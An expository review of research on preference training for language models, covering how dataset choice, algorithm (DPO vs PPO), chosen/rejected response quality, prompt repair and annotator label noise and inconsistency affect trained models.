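Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, varied the data and the algorithm separately. They started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2 that could already follow instructions. They used DPO to train a copy on each of 14 preference datasets, counting two versions of one called UltraFeedback. They then tested every copy on 11 benchmarks, grouped the results into six categories and averaged the six scores. These are some of the results:

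| Training data | Who judged the responses | Pairs | Safety | Instruction following | Average of six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Visitors to a public site | 34,269 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| StackExchange | Voters on a public forum | 500,000 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| HelpSteer | Annotators | 9,270 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
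| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dialogue data) | Annotators | 158,530 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| Nectar | AI | 180,099 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 60,908 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

The models' average scores range from 51.5 to 61.0 depending on the preference dataset, a spread of 9.5 points. When Ivison and colleagues compared algorithms on five of the datasets, PPO beat DPO by an average of 0.7 points. Taken at face value, the choice of data mattered over ten times as much as the choice of algorithm.

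Much of that spread comes from one dataset, Chatbot Arena 2024. Training on it cut the safety score by 33.7 points, which lowered the average by 5.6 points. The overall decline was smaller because the model improved slightly, on average, in the other five categories. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's visitors tend to prefer more toxic answers, so a developer who wanted a safe model would not use their votes without screening them. Without the two Chatbot Arena datasets, the spread falls to 4.8 points. UltraFeedback beat the median dataset by 3.8 points and Nectar by 1.8. Including the worst datasets makes the choice of data look more influential, while the algorithm comparison covered only two methods, both well established.

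PPO's advantage also varied with the dataset, from 0.1 points on HH-RLHF to 1.2 on both UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena 2023, which were the best and worst of the five datasets. With UltraFeedback, replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one added another 0.6 points. Together, PPO and the larger reward model added 1.8 points, the same gain as switching from Nectar to UltraFeedback.

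Later writers have often quoted a more dramatic comparison. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of the field, cites an 8% improvement from better data and 2.5% from PPO as evidence that data quality matters most. These figures come from different tests. The 8% is roughly the largest gain in truthfulness and instruction following over a model with no preference training, while the 2.5% is PPO's largest gain over DPO in maths. On the overall average, DPO with UltraFeedback gained 4.2 points over no preference training, and PPO added 1.2. The gain from data still appears larger, although some of the 4.2 points are due to DPO.

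Training on UltraFeedback mainly improved truthfulness, which rose from 56.6 to 69.3, and instruction following. Factual knowledge scores differed by no more than about a point across datasets.

AI models judged the responses in the best dataset, which scored 2.9 points higher than HH-RLHF, the best human-labelled dataset. This may weaken the case for spending more on human labels, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so the comparison cannot show that AI labels are better.

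UltraFeedback's two versions share the same prompts and pool of responses, so comparing them is cleaner. The AI judge gave each response an overall score and separate scores for several qualities. The model scored 61.0 on average when the mean of the separate scores determined which response was better, and 60.3 when the overall score did. That 0.7-point gain matched PPO's average advantage over DPO and required no new data.

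### More pairs or different pairs

HelpSteer did about as well as HH-RLHF with a seventeenth as many pairs. Ivison and colleagues also trained on smaller random samples of three datasets, which shows the effect of size alone. Cutting StackExchange from 500,000 pairs to 60,908 lowered the score by 1.1 points. Cutting Nectar to the same size lowered it by 0.8 points, and cutting HH-RLHF to that size lowered it by 0.3. Each doubling of a dataset therefore added between 0.2 and 0.5 points.

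Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) studied size more closely in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena and the safety dataset SafeRLHF. They also proposed three ways to compare preference datasets.

**Effective sample size** describes how much a reward model improves as it trains on more of a dataset. Reward models gained the most from SafeRLHF, where each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out pairs by 2.4% to 4.7%, depending on the model. A reward model needed at least half of SafeRLHF to reach 95% of its final accuracy, but only 10–25% of HH-RLHF, so most of HH-RLHF added little accuracy. Larger reward models gained less from each doubling, presumably because they had learned more in pretraining.

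Those gains were on new pairs from the same dataset. Shen and colleagues also used RewardBench, a public test of how well reward models rank answers in areas such as chat, reasoning and safety. Training on more pairs from the same dataset often made no difference to the RewardBench score and sometimes lowered it. In one case, a reward model trained on 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF beat one trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF, presumably on safety, where SafeRLHF led at every size. UltraFeedback led on chat and HH-RLHF on reasoning, so the best dataset depended on what the reward model was for.

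**Noise invariance** is how much of its accuracy a reward model keeps when researchers deliberately flip some preference labels. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy, and at least 90% in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. The flips mostly moved predictions closer to 50–50 without reversing them.

The share of accuracy a reward model keeps when labels are flipped overstates its robustness, because guessing is right half the time. If a model that is right on 70% of pairs keeps 95% of that accuracy, it is still right on 66.5%. If it keeps 79%, it is right on only about 55% and has lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. The 79% figure came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, so even a large model may not be robust to flipped labels.

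**Information content** is how much the two responses in a pair differ. Shen and colleagues measured it by the cosine similarity of the responses' embeddings (lists of numbers representing their meaning), which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. They counted pairs below 0.8 as high in information. Training on these pairs instead of an equal number of random ones often helped the smallest reward model but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more.

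One reason may be that similarity in overall meaning is a poor guide to how much a reward model can learn from a pair of answers. Two medical answers that differ only in the dose would score as nearly identical, but a reward model could learn something important from a label on that pair. It would learn almost nothing from two answers on unrelated topics, even though they would score as very different.

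Shen and colleagues trained no policies, so they could not test whether a better reward model led to better answers. Ivison and colleagues found that it sometimes doesn't. Training their 13-billion-parameter reward model on a mixture of datasets instead of UltraFeedback alone raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the average score of the policy trained against it fell slightly, from 62.2 to 61.6.

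An experiment that did train policies also found that the number of preference pairs mattered much less than which pairs were used. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained reward models on different subsets of the human-labelled HH-RLHF dataset and used PPO to train a Llama 2 model against each. GPT-4 compared the policy's answers with the dataset's own chosen responses. The policy won 80.1% of the time with all the pairs and 80.5% with a random 40% of them. With the 60% of pairs whose responses an initial reward model scored furthest apart, it won 89.8% of the time. The last figure is probably a little high because it is the best result from several cut-offs, but the gain over using all the pairs is still large.

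### The chosen response

If some pairs improve a model much more than others, developers need to know why. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested separately how each of the two responses in a pair affects training. They collected five responses to each prompt, used a reward model to rank them from best to worst, and built datasets that differed only in which two they paired. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each dataset and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge and corrects for length.

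In preference pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts, when the rejected response was always the worst, changing the chosen response from the second-worst to the best raised the trained model's win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best, changing the rejected response from the second-best to the worst raised the win rate only from 33.6% to 36.5%. Scores on other tests changed less. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the same improvement in the chosen response raised the score only from 79.3% to 80.4%.

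Improving the chosen response also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected one, so Pan, Cai and colleagues tested the two changes separately. The win rate rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points when they improved both responses and kept the gap about the same, and by 0.8 to 1.4 points when they kept the chosen responses and widened the gap.

Their mathematical analysis suggests why. Let π_w(y|x) be the probability that response *y* appears as the chosen response to prompt *x*, and π_l(y|x) the probability that it appears as the rejected one. If the dataset's makers draw the two independently, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is:

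$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the rejected responses come from the starting model, so that π_l equals π_ref, and β is 1, then π_l and π_ref cancel. The policy reproduces the chosen responses and cannot do better than they do. In a related experiment, Pan, Cai and colleagues used the best responses as the chosen ones and had the current policy generate the rejected ones during training. The win rate was 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for a model that only imitated the chosen responses, so most of the benefit came from copying the examples when they were good enough.

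### The gap between responses

The same formula implies that a model can improve on its examples. Suppose 30% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones check their own arithmetic, while the starting model does so 40% of the time. Imitating the chosen responses would make it check less often. Under the formula, if the responses differ in no other way, DPO with β = 1 multiplies the odds of checking by (0.3/0.2)/(0.7/0.8), or 1.71. The share of answers with a check rises from 40% to 53%, which is higher than in either set of examples.

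Preference training can push a trait far beyond its level in the training examples. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with bold headings. The starting model used an average of 5.9 per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, but using DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised it to 81, and nearly every word became a heading. The pairs favored more headings without setting a limit. Similarly, a dataset in which the chosen answers were slightly more flattering than the rejected ones could presumably make a model much more flattering than any of its examples.

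Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on general training. They started from the same model that Pan, Cai and colleagues used, an early 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. Its developers had originally improved it with preference data in which OpenAI's GPT-4o judged responses from much stronger models, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues replaced all of this data with responses from two small models. They always labelled the 3-billion-parameter model's response as better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's, without judging either.

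The model trained on these pairs averaged 63.4 on 11 benchmarks, compared with 63.0 for the model trained on the original data. The starting model scored 57.2, and the small model that wrote the chosen responses scored 57.5. The assumption that the larger model writes better answers matched GPT-4o's judgment on 80.5% of pairs.

The method depends on a difference between larger and smaller models, so it suits skills that improve with size, such as maths. It gives developers no obvious way to teach preferences unrelated to model size, such as how warm a product should sound. The labels also recorded no judgment at all, which is another reason to treat the value of good preference data and the value of human judgment as separate questions.

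Geng and colleagues also built 21 datasets from pairs of models of different sizes. Performance improved as the quality gap between the paired responses widened to about 0.55 points, as rated by GPT-4o on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses helped until they were about as good as the starting model's own, but improving them further added little.

This seems to contradict Pan, Cai and colleagues, who found that the quality of the chosen response mattered most. One possible explanation is that their weaker chosen responses were worse than what the starting model already wrote. Geng and colleagues saw a similar penalty when a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses, with an average of only 59.3 after training. But the two teams measured quality on different scales, so this is a guess. If it is right, chosen responses need to be at least as good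 as the starting model's own and clearly better than the rejected ones. Paying for better responses than that may bring little more, at least on these benchmarks.

Preference training can make a model worse even when the chosen response in each pair is better than the rejected one. This happened when the chosen responses came from a 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones came from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Geng and colleagues suspect that both responses were much better than anything the trained model could write, so lowering the probability of the rejected one discouraged good behaviour.

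Developers have adopted the method for newer models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes building preference data for an open reasoning model by pairing good responses with much worse ones, after imitating the good responses had stopped helping. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes reusing the pairs for a mixture of experts, an architecture in which only some parts of the network process each piece of text. DPO at first made this model less accurate. The developers fixed the problem by turning off the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the parts, and they kept the same pairs, so a developer who had tested only the first configuration might have blamed the data.

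If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, the trained model can also learn superficial habits that distinguish the two writers rather than what makes a response better. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that a model with a billion parameters performed worse when trained on pairs from a single strong model and a single weak one than when trained on an existing preference dataset. It proposes using several models to write the chosen responses and several to write the rejected ones, so that such habits are a less reliable sign of which response was chosen.

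### The prompt

A vague prompt can spoil a preference pair. If a request refers to a document that isn't there, for example, every answer will be poor, and choosing the least bad one teaches the model little. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) tried repairing such prompts. They had the model being trained write two answers to each of 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts and scored the answers with a reward model. When the lower score fell below a threshold, GPT-4o criticised the prompt on seven criteria, such as clarity and completeness, and then rewrote it. The model being trained answered the new version, and the process repeated up to three times.

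Repairing the prompts in the preference data raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of a Llama 3 model trained with DPO from 11.9% to 18.8%. The win rate before preference training was 7.5%, so the repairs added 6.9 percentage points, compared with 4.4 from training on the original data. Filtering the data instead of repairing it gave only 9.0%. Human reviewers found that 88.4% of the rewritten prompts kept the original task.

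Some of this gain may depend on the reward model, which both picked the prompts to repair and labelled the resulting pairs. When Lee, Lee and Chang used a different reward model for the labels, the gain shrank from 6.9 points to 2.2. The improvement was also below one point in experiments where the model generated new training responses over several rounds. Training only on repaired prompts is also risky because real users write vague ones, and the model gets less practice at asking what they meant.

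### Whether the ordering holds on newer models

Ivison and colleagues ranked preference data first, the algorithm second and the reward model third. Newer experiments support part of this ranking. The choice of dataset still matters on newer models, but less than the original 9.5-point spread suggests, and some changes of algorithm matter more.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) is the closest repeat of the dataset comparison. It used DPO to train eight newer models on five public datasets, kept the other training settings fixed and averaged scores on 14 benchmarks. The gap between the best and worst dataset ranged from 1.9 to 5.2 points across the eight models, and was 3.8 for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5 for Qwen 2.5 7B. TuluDPO ranked first for every model. HelpSteer, which had been competitive with HH-RLHF in the earlier study, ranked near the bottom for most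 models.

Djuhera and colleagues then selected pairs from all five datasets to make UltraMix, which was 30% smaller than TuluDPO but beat it on every model, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. After selecting 187,000 pairs mainly for quality, they noticed that the mixture had too few requests for information and reasoning problems. As a last step, they added 3,000 of these, accepting prompts of only average quality. This change in composition increased the dataset by less than 2% but raised the average score of each of the eight models by 0.2 to 0.7 points.

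These benchmarks mostly cover knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, and none is a dedicated safety test. The narrower gaps may partly reflect what the researchers measured, because the choice of data mattered most for safety in the earlier study. Safety is also closer to what alignment researchers care about.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 alternative loss functions on a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained only on maths problems from GSM8K. None of the alternatives did significantly better than DPO, and Li concludes that changing the loss function makes a difference of about one point. That estimate looks too precise, because gains of a few points remain possible. The best alternative beat DPO by an average of 4.1 points over five runs, though this was not significant after correcting for 19 comparisons. SimPO did 11.5 points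 worse than DPO on this model but 2 points better on one with 7 billion parameters.

Other algorithmic changes had larger effects. Online reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own new attempts, scored 58.0% on GSM8K, compared with 49.1% for DPO. But on general benchmarks, all the methods Li compared finished within half a point of each other. Li takes this to mean that the algorithm matters mainly on the trained task. A simpler explanation is that the preference pairs were about school maths and taught the models little about anything else, since no method moved the general score by more than 0.3 points from where it started.

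In some experiments, the choice of algorithm matters more than the choice of preference data. In the study by Lin and colleagues, selecting the best pairs raised the win rate by 9.7 points with PPO and 6.8 with DPO. On the full dataset, PPO's win rate was 80.1% and DPO's was 66.8%, a difference of 13.3 points that came almost entirely from harmlessness. The exact difference should be treated with some caution, because the study was not designed to compare the algorithms and PPO trained on extra prompts.

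Whether the data or the algorithm matters more can differ even between two similar models. In Lee, Lee and Chang's experiments, repairing the prompts improved Llama 3 by 6.9 points, while switching from DPO to SimPO improved it by 4.0. A Mistral model of similar size gained 1.7 points from the repaired prompts and 3.9 from the switch.

These rankings don't directly show where a developer should spend the next dollar. Most of the experiments compare free, public datasets, so they measure the benefit of choosing well among existing data, whereas a company deciding whether to hire annotators needs to know the benefit of collecting more. They also leave out most of the cost of the alternatives, such as the extra computing that PPO needs. Lee, Lee and Chang report that criticising and rewriting a prompt cost about a quarter of a cent, or $83 for one pass over all 32,000 prompts. Improving data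 can evidently be very cheap, but this figure is for work done by an AI model, not human annotators.

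## Whether labelling errors average out

Correcting wrong labels is worth paying for only if the errors would not otherwise cancel out. Reward models keep most of their accuracy when researchers flip 30% of the labels at random, which suggests that a developer could often buy more labels instead of better ones. This works when the errors are random, but not when many annotators make the same mistake for the same reason.

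### Errors made by chance

Suppose a share *p* of annotators truly prefer response A, and chance then flips each label with probability *r*. The recorded votes for A are the genuine ones that survived plus the votes for B that flipped:

$$p_{\text{recorded}} = (1-r)\,p + r\,(1-p) = (1-2r)\,p + r$$

Subtracting one half from each side gives the majority's lead over an even split:

$$p_{\text{recorded}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2r)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

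Flips shrink the majority preference but cannot reverse it while the flip rate *r* is below one half. If *r* is 0.3, an 80% preference for response A appears in the labels as 62%. Response A is still the favourite, but its margin above 50% has fallen from 30 points to 12.

A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. The margin of error in a vote shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so a lead 0.4 times as large needs about 1/0.4², or roughly six, times as many labels. For a pair as lopsided as this one, the figure is nearer nine, because votes that split 62–38 vary more than votes that split 80–20. In general, a flip rate of *r* multiplies the number of labels needed by about 1/(1 − 2*r*)², as in the theory of robust DPO. At a flip rate of one half, the labels contain no information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that the robust loss also breaks down there,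 because it divides by zero.

Labelling errors average out only if the flip rate stays below one half on each kind of pair, and an overall average can hide exceptions. Pan and colleagues argue that error rates in preference data depend on the item, with complex or ambiguous prompts producing more disagreement. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of easy and hard pairs, and annotators get 5% of the easy pairs and 55% of the hard ones wrong. The average error rate is 30%, but on the hard pairs an 80% preference for the better response appears as 47% in the labels, so the worse response wins. An error rate above one half is also a sign that something is misleading the annotators, since random guessing would get only about half the pairs wrong.

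### Errors that lean the same way

Suppose the shorter of two answers is better, but 60% of annotators favour the longer one. The table compares this case with the earlier example of an 80% preference and 30% random flips.

| Labels on the pair | Chance that the majority is right, random flips | Chance that the majority is right, lean towards length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 40% |
| 11 | 80% | 25% |
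| 101 | 99% | 2% |

More labels make the right result nearly certain when the errors are random flips, but make the wrong result nearly certain when the errors come from the lean towards length. Few real pairs have 101 labels, but a reward model pools what it learns from similar pairs, so it can learn the same bias from thousands of pairs labelled once each.

Consistent errors are harmless if they are unrelated to which response is better. For example, if some annotators tend to pick whichever response appears first, shuffling the order makes this habit favour good and bad responses equally. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that two unequal error rates have the same effect on training as a single flip rate between them. If annotators wrongly choose the left-hand response 30% of the time and the right-hand one 10% of the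 time, shuffling turns this into a flip rate of 20%. Shuffling can't remove a preference for longer responses, because a response is the same length wherever it appears.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models trained on HelpSteer2 and found that a systematic shift in the ratings made almost no difference to the models' scores. A similar distinction may explain this, since such a shift changes how annotators use the scale but presumably not which kinds of response they favour. Corrupting 25% of the labels at random also did little harm overall, although performance fell more on reasoning and difficult chat questions than on safety.

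Random errors can make a systematic error worse. In an earlier example, annotators preferred accurate answers 80% of the time and flattering ones 60% of the time, so accuracy added 1.39 to an answer's score and flattery added 0.41. If accuracy is hard to check and random mistakes flip 30% of the judgments about it, accuracy adds only 0.49. At a flip rate of 35%, it adds 0.36, less than flattery does, so a flattering, wrong answer outscores a blunt, accurate one however many labels the developer collects.

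Averaging also works less well when annotators' errors are correlated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use a standard formula from survey statistics to show how much less. If annotators work in groups of *n*, and ρ is the correlation between the judgments of people in the same group, the effective number of annotators is the actual number divided by

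$$1 + (n-1)\,\rho$$

With 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so the annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The margin of error on an even split grows from about 3 percentage points to 14. These figures are only an illustration, because nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF annotators. Correlation by itself makes the result less certain, but a bias shared by the annotators would make it wrong even if each of them worked alone.

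### What the errors do to a trained policy

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how random errors affect the policy itself. They used an 11-billion-parameter reward model to label pairs of summaries and dialogue responses, and treated those labels as correct. They then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels and used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model on them. Finally, they used the same reward model to measure how often the trained model's answers beat those it gave before DPO.

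Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of the labels were wrong, but at 50% it made the model worse. The formula for random flips predicts this kind of curve. Compared with noise-free data, the number of labels needed is about 6 times as large at 30% noise, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%, so a dataset of fixed size becomes too small quite suddenly as noise increases.

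The amount of noise in real datasets therefore matters a great deal, and estimates of it disagree. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%. Gao and colleagues collected published estimates that mostly fall between 20% and 40%, which is close to the steep part of the curve. In their experiments, two standard precautions, a stronger KL penalty and dropout (which randomly disables parts of a network during training), did not reduce the damage. Discarding low-confidence pairs helped with some types of noise.

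They also concluded that the amount of noise mattered and its type did not. But they compared only three types: uniform label flips, flips that are more likely when two responses are close in quality, and random errors in a reward model's scores. None of these favours a particular feature of the responses.

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue data after flipping some of the labels. They chose which pairs to flip at random in one set of runs, and by length in the other, so that the labels favoured shorter responses. They measured how often the trained model ranked new pairs correctly, where guessing would score 50%. Dr. DPO is a version of DPO designed to withstand noise.

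| Labels flipped | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% |

Flipping 10% of the labels by length hurt DPO more than flipping 40% at random. The exact sizes of the effects are doubtful, since DPO did better with 20% of labels flipped by length than with 10%, but the direction is clear because length-based flips did more damage than random ones at every rate, with both DPO and Dr. DPO. Dr. DPO beat ordinary DPO at every rate of random flips, but fell below it once 20% of the labels were flipped by length. Dr. DPO may share a weakness with SelectiveRM, which can discount correct labels that disagree with a consistent error.

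Cho and colleagues propose GAPO, a method that gives less weight to pairs whose ranking changes most when the model's parameters move slightly. With length-based flips, it did better than DPO when 20% of labels were wrong, scoring 58.3%, but no better at 40%. It is also imprecise at detecting wrong labels. In a test with 20% random flips, only about 30% of the pairs it weighted least had a flipped label.

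Even random errors reduced performance in a further experiment, which trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback. With the original labels, SimPO raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 17.1% to 32.1%. With 20% of the labels flipped at random, the win rate reached only 25.1%, so the flips removed nearly half the gain. Random errors may not change which response is favoured overall, but a developer with a fixed dataset still ends up with a worse model.

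### Whether there was a preference to record

These experiments begin with labels that the researchers treat as correct and then damage some of them. With human labels there may be no correct version underneath. Ghafouri and colleagues, who argue that annotators' responses often don't reflect preferences at all, draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about. They sort responses into four types:

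| Type | What lies behind the response | Typical sign | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real view | A different answer when the same item comes back | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view assembled on the spot | A different answer when the wording changes | Ask the question better |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | An illogical rating, or one that depends on order | Fix the task or screen annotators |
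| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps not fully settled | Similar answers across time and wording | Train on it |

They also suggest comparing someone's answers to different items that involve the same value. None of these checks would catch annotators who consistently apply different meanings of a word, such as one who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean comforting. Detecting such differences takes interviews or statistical comparisons between groups of annotators.

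The types should behave differently when a developer averages them. Someone with no view who answers at random adds no information, like a label with a flip rate of one half, but doesn't bias the result. A constructed preference is more dangerous because, if it depends on wording and everyone reads the same wording, the errors may all point in the same direction.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in two public datasets in which the same annotators rated similar or identical items more than once. In PRISM, people from many countries scored chatbot responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests. Both used scales of roughly 0 to 100. The researchers counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent, and found that 35.7% of the similar pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. For PRISM, they report 19.9% in their main results but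 about 55% in a check that covered many more pairs, so the true rate is unclear.

They examined 44 PRISM cases in which someone had given inconsistent scores to identical responses from the same model. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. That answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

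These shares describe only cases already known to be inconsistent, so they don't show that 57% of labels are meaningless. The sorting also relied on the researchers' own view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. All 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk counted as non-attitudes, which follows almost directly from that method. A developer may not lose much if people have no settled view of how good a greeting is.

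PluriHarms gives a more direct test of averaging. It contains three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent despite their different wording:

| Subject of the request | Annotators whose two ratings differed by over 30 points | Average harm rating, first wording | Average harm rating, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
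| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

About the same share of annotators changed their ratings sharply for the app and for the reactor. For the app, the changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, leaving the averages 1.1 points apart. For the reactor, most went in one direction, and the averages differed by 14.9 points. Adding a hundred annotators would probably not have closed that gap. However, one researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some annotators may have seen a real difference between a request to ignore alarms and one to suppress an automatic shutdown.

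Ghafouri and colleagues then compared more and less consistent annotators. They measured how much each person's harm ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, relative to random groups of that person's ratings. The more consistent half rated requests 13.19 points more harmful on average. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. Age, income, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not screen for it in advance.

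This suggests that inconsistent ratings lean towards leniency, but the pattern may be partly an artifact of the measure. A theme can contain both mild and serious requests, so an annotator who distinguishes between them will look inconsistent, while one who condemns the whole theme will look reliable. Having annotators rate the same items more than once would better separate inconsistency from careful judgment.

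The choice of annotators also affected majority verdicts. The researchers simulated panels of five people and called a request harmful if most of them rated it above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the verdict on 18.6% of requests. The paper's appendix lists 17 flips when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but does not give the total number of requests. Some verdicts would presumably flip with any change of voters, since panels of five often split three to two, and the study did not compare these results with those from a random half.

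The changed verdicts may not be better ones. Ghafouri and colleagues did not compare the filtered verdicts with an independent standard or retrain a reward model on them, and they say that any benefit to reward models remains an open question. Their results also come from ratings of single items. People may well be more consistent when they compare two answers side by side, as most preference datasets ask them to do.

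### Why annotators disagree

Yeh and colleagues had three members of their lab relabel 160 comparisons from Anthropic's dialogue data, with the option of calling both responses good or both bad. The majority contradicted the original label on 25% of the comparisons and judged both responses bad on another 25%. The three agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

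They then traced the unreliable labels to six sources. The table gives each source's share for pairs on which the three relabellers disagreed and for pairs in which they agreed both responses were bad.

| Source of unreliability | Pairs with low agreement | Pairs where both responses were bad |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mistake by the original annotator | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question or missing context | 28% | 0% |
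| Different criteria | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 37% | 0% |
| Both responses harmful | 0% | 39% |
| Both responses wrong or irrelevant | 4% | 36% |

A plain mistake is a label that almost anyone would reverse on a second look. In one case, a user who liked board games asked what else to do on a date. The original annotator chose an answer that kept discussing board games over one that suggested dancing, a hike or cooking together.

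The table probably makes such mistakes look rarer than they are. When all three relabellers agree that the original annotator chose the wrong response, the pair has high agreement and one acceptable answer, so it appears in neither column. The 25% of labels that the majority contradicted probably include many of these mistakes, so the 2% figure doesn't show that rechecking labels is pointless.

Only some of the six sources of error are likely to average out. Occasional slips should, and so should choices between two equally bad responses if annotators pick at random. But annotators may instead favour the more polite or better formatted response, and that bias would not average out. In one pair, a user planned to rob a neighbour's house, and both responses helped. Either label would reward a response that a developer would want the model to avoid, so collecting more votes on the pair would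 not help.

Labellers can also disagree because they use different criteria and thresholds. When a user asks for software that reads books aloud, some labellers want an immediate recommendation and others want the assistant to ask about the user's budget first. Averaging their labels gives the balance of opinion among those labellers, which may differ from what the model's users want even if the average is very precise.

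The percentages are rough because they come from only 160 pairs, relabelled by three closely connected people. These relabellers also had their own views of what counts as harmful or helpful, so where they contradicted the original annotator, the original label was not necessarily wrong.

### Time pressure, shortcuts and sabotage

Some labelling errors stem from working conditions. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, whose median pay was $15 an hour. Of those who were given an estimated time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the work accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

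The survey did not measure mistakes, and people who respond to a union's survey may be unhappier than other workers. But hurried annotators who don't have time to check a claim can still see how long, confident and tidy an answer is, and they are likely to judge by those cues instead. If thousands of people do this, their errors will tend in the same direction.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that psychological strain on annotators could have a similar effect. They suspect that annotators who spend long periods reading about abuse or self-harm come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Suppose this affects 20% of the labels and makes a comforting answer 15 percentage points more likely to win in each of those comparisons. An even vote then becomes 53–47, which adds about 0.12 to the comforting answer's score. Under the exact solution to the RLHF objective with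 β = 0.1, that multiplies the odds of the model giving the comforting answer rather than the other one by 3.3. This is still a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it. Most evidence of such strain comes from content moderators, and nobody has shown that strain changes preference labels.

Annotators who use AI without the developer's knowledge could shift the vote in the same way. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes a contractor who said that people working on OpenAI's models lost their jobs for this "all the time", but no one has published a rate. If a fifth of the labels came from one chatbot that favoured flattering answers 15 points more than people do, the vote would again move by 3 points.

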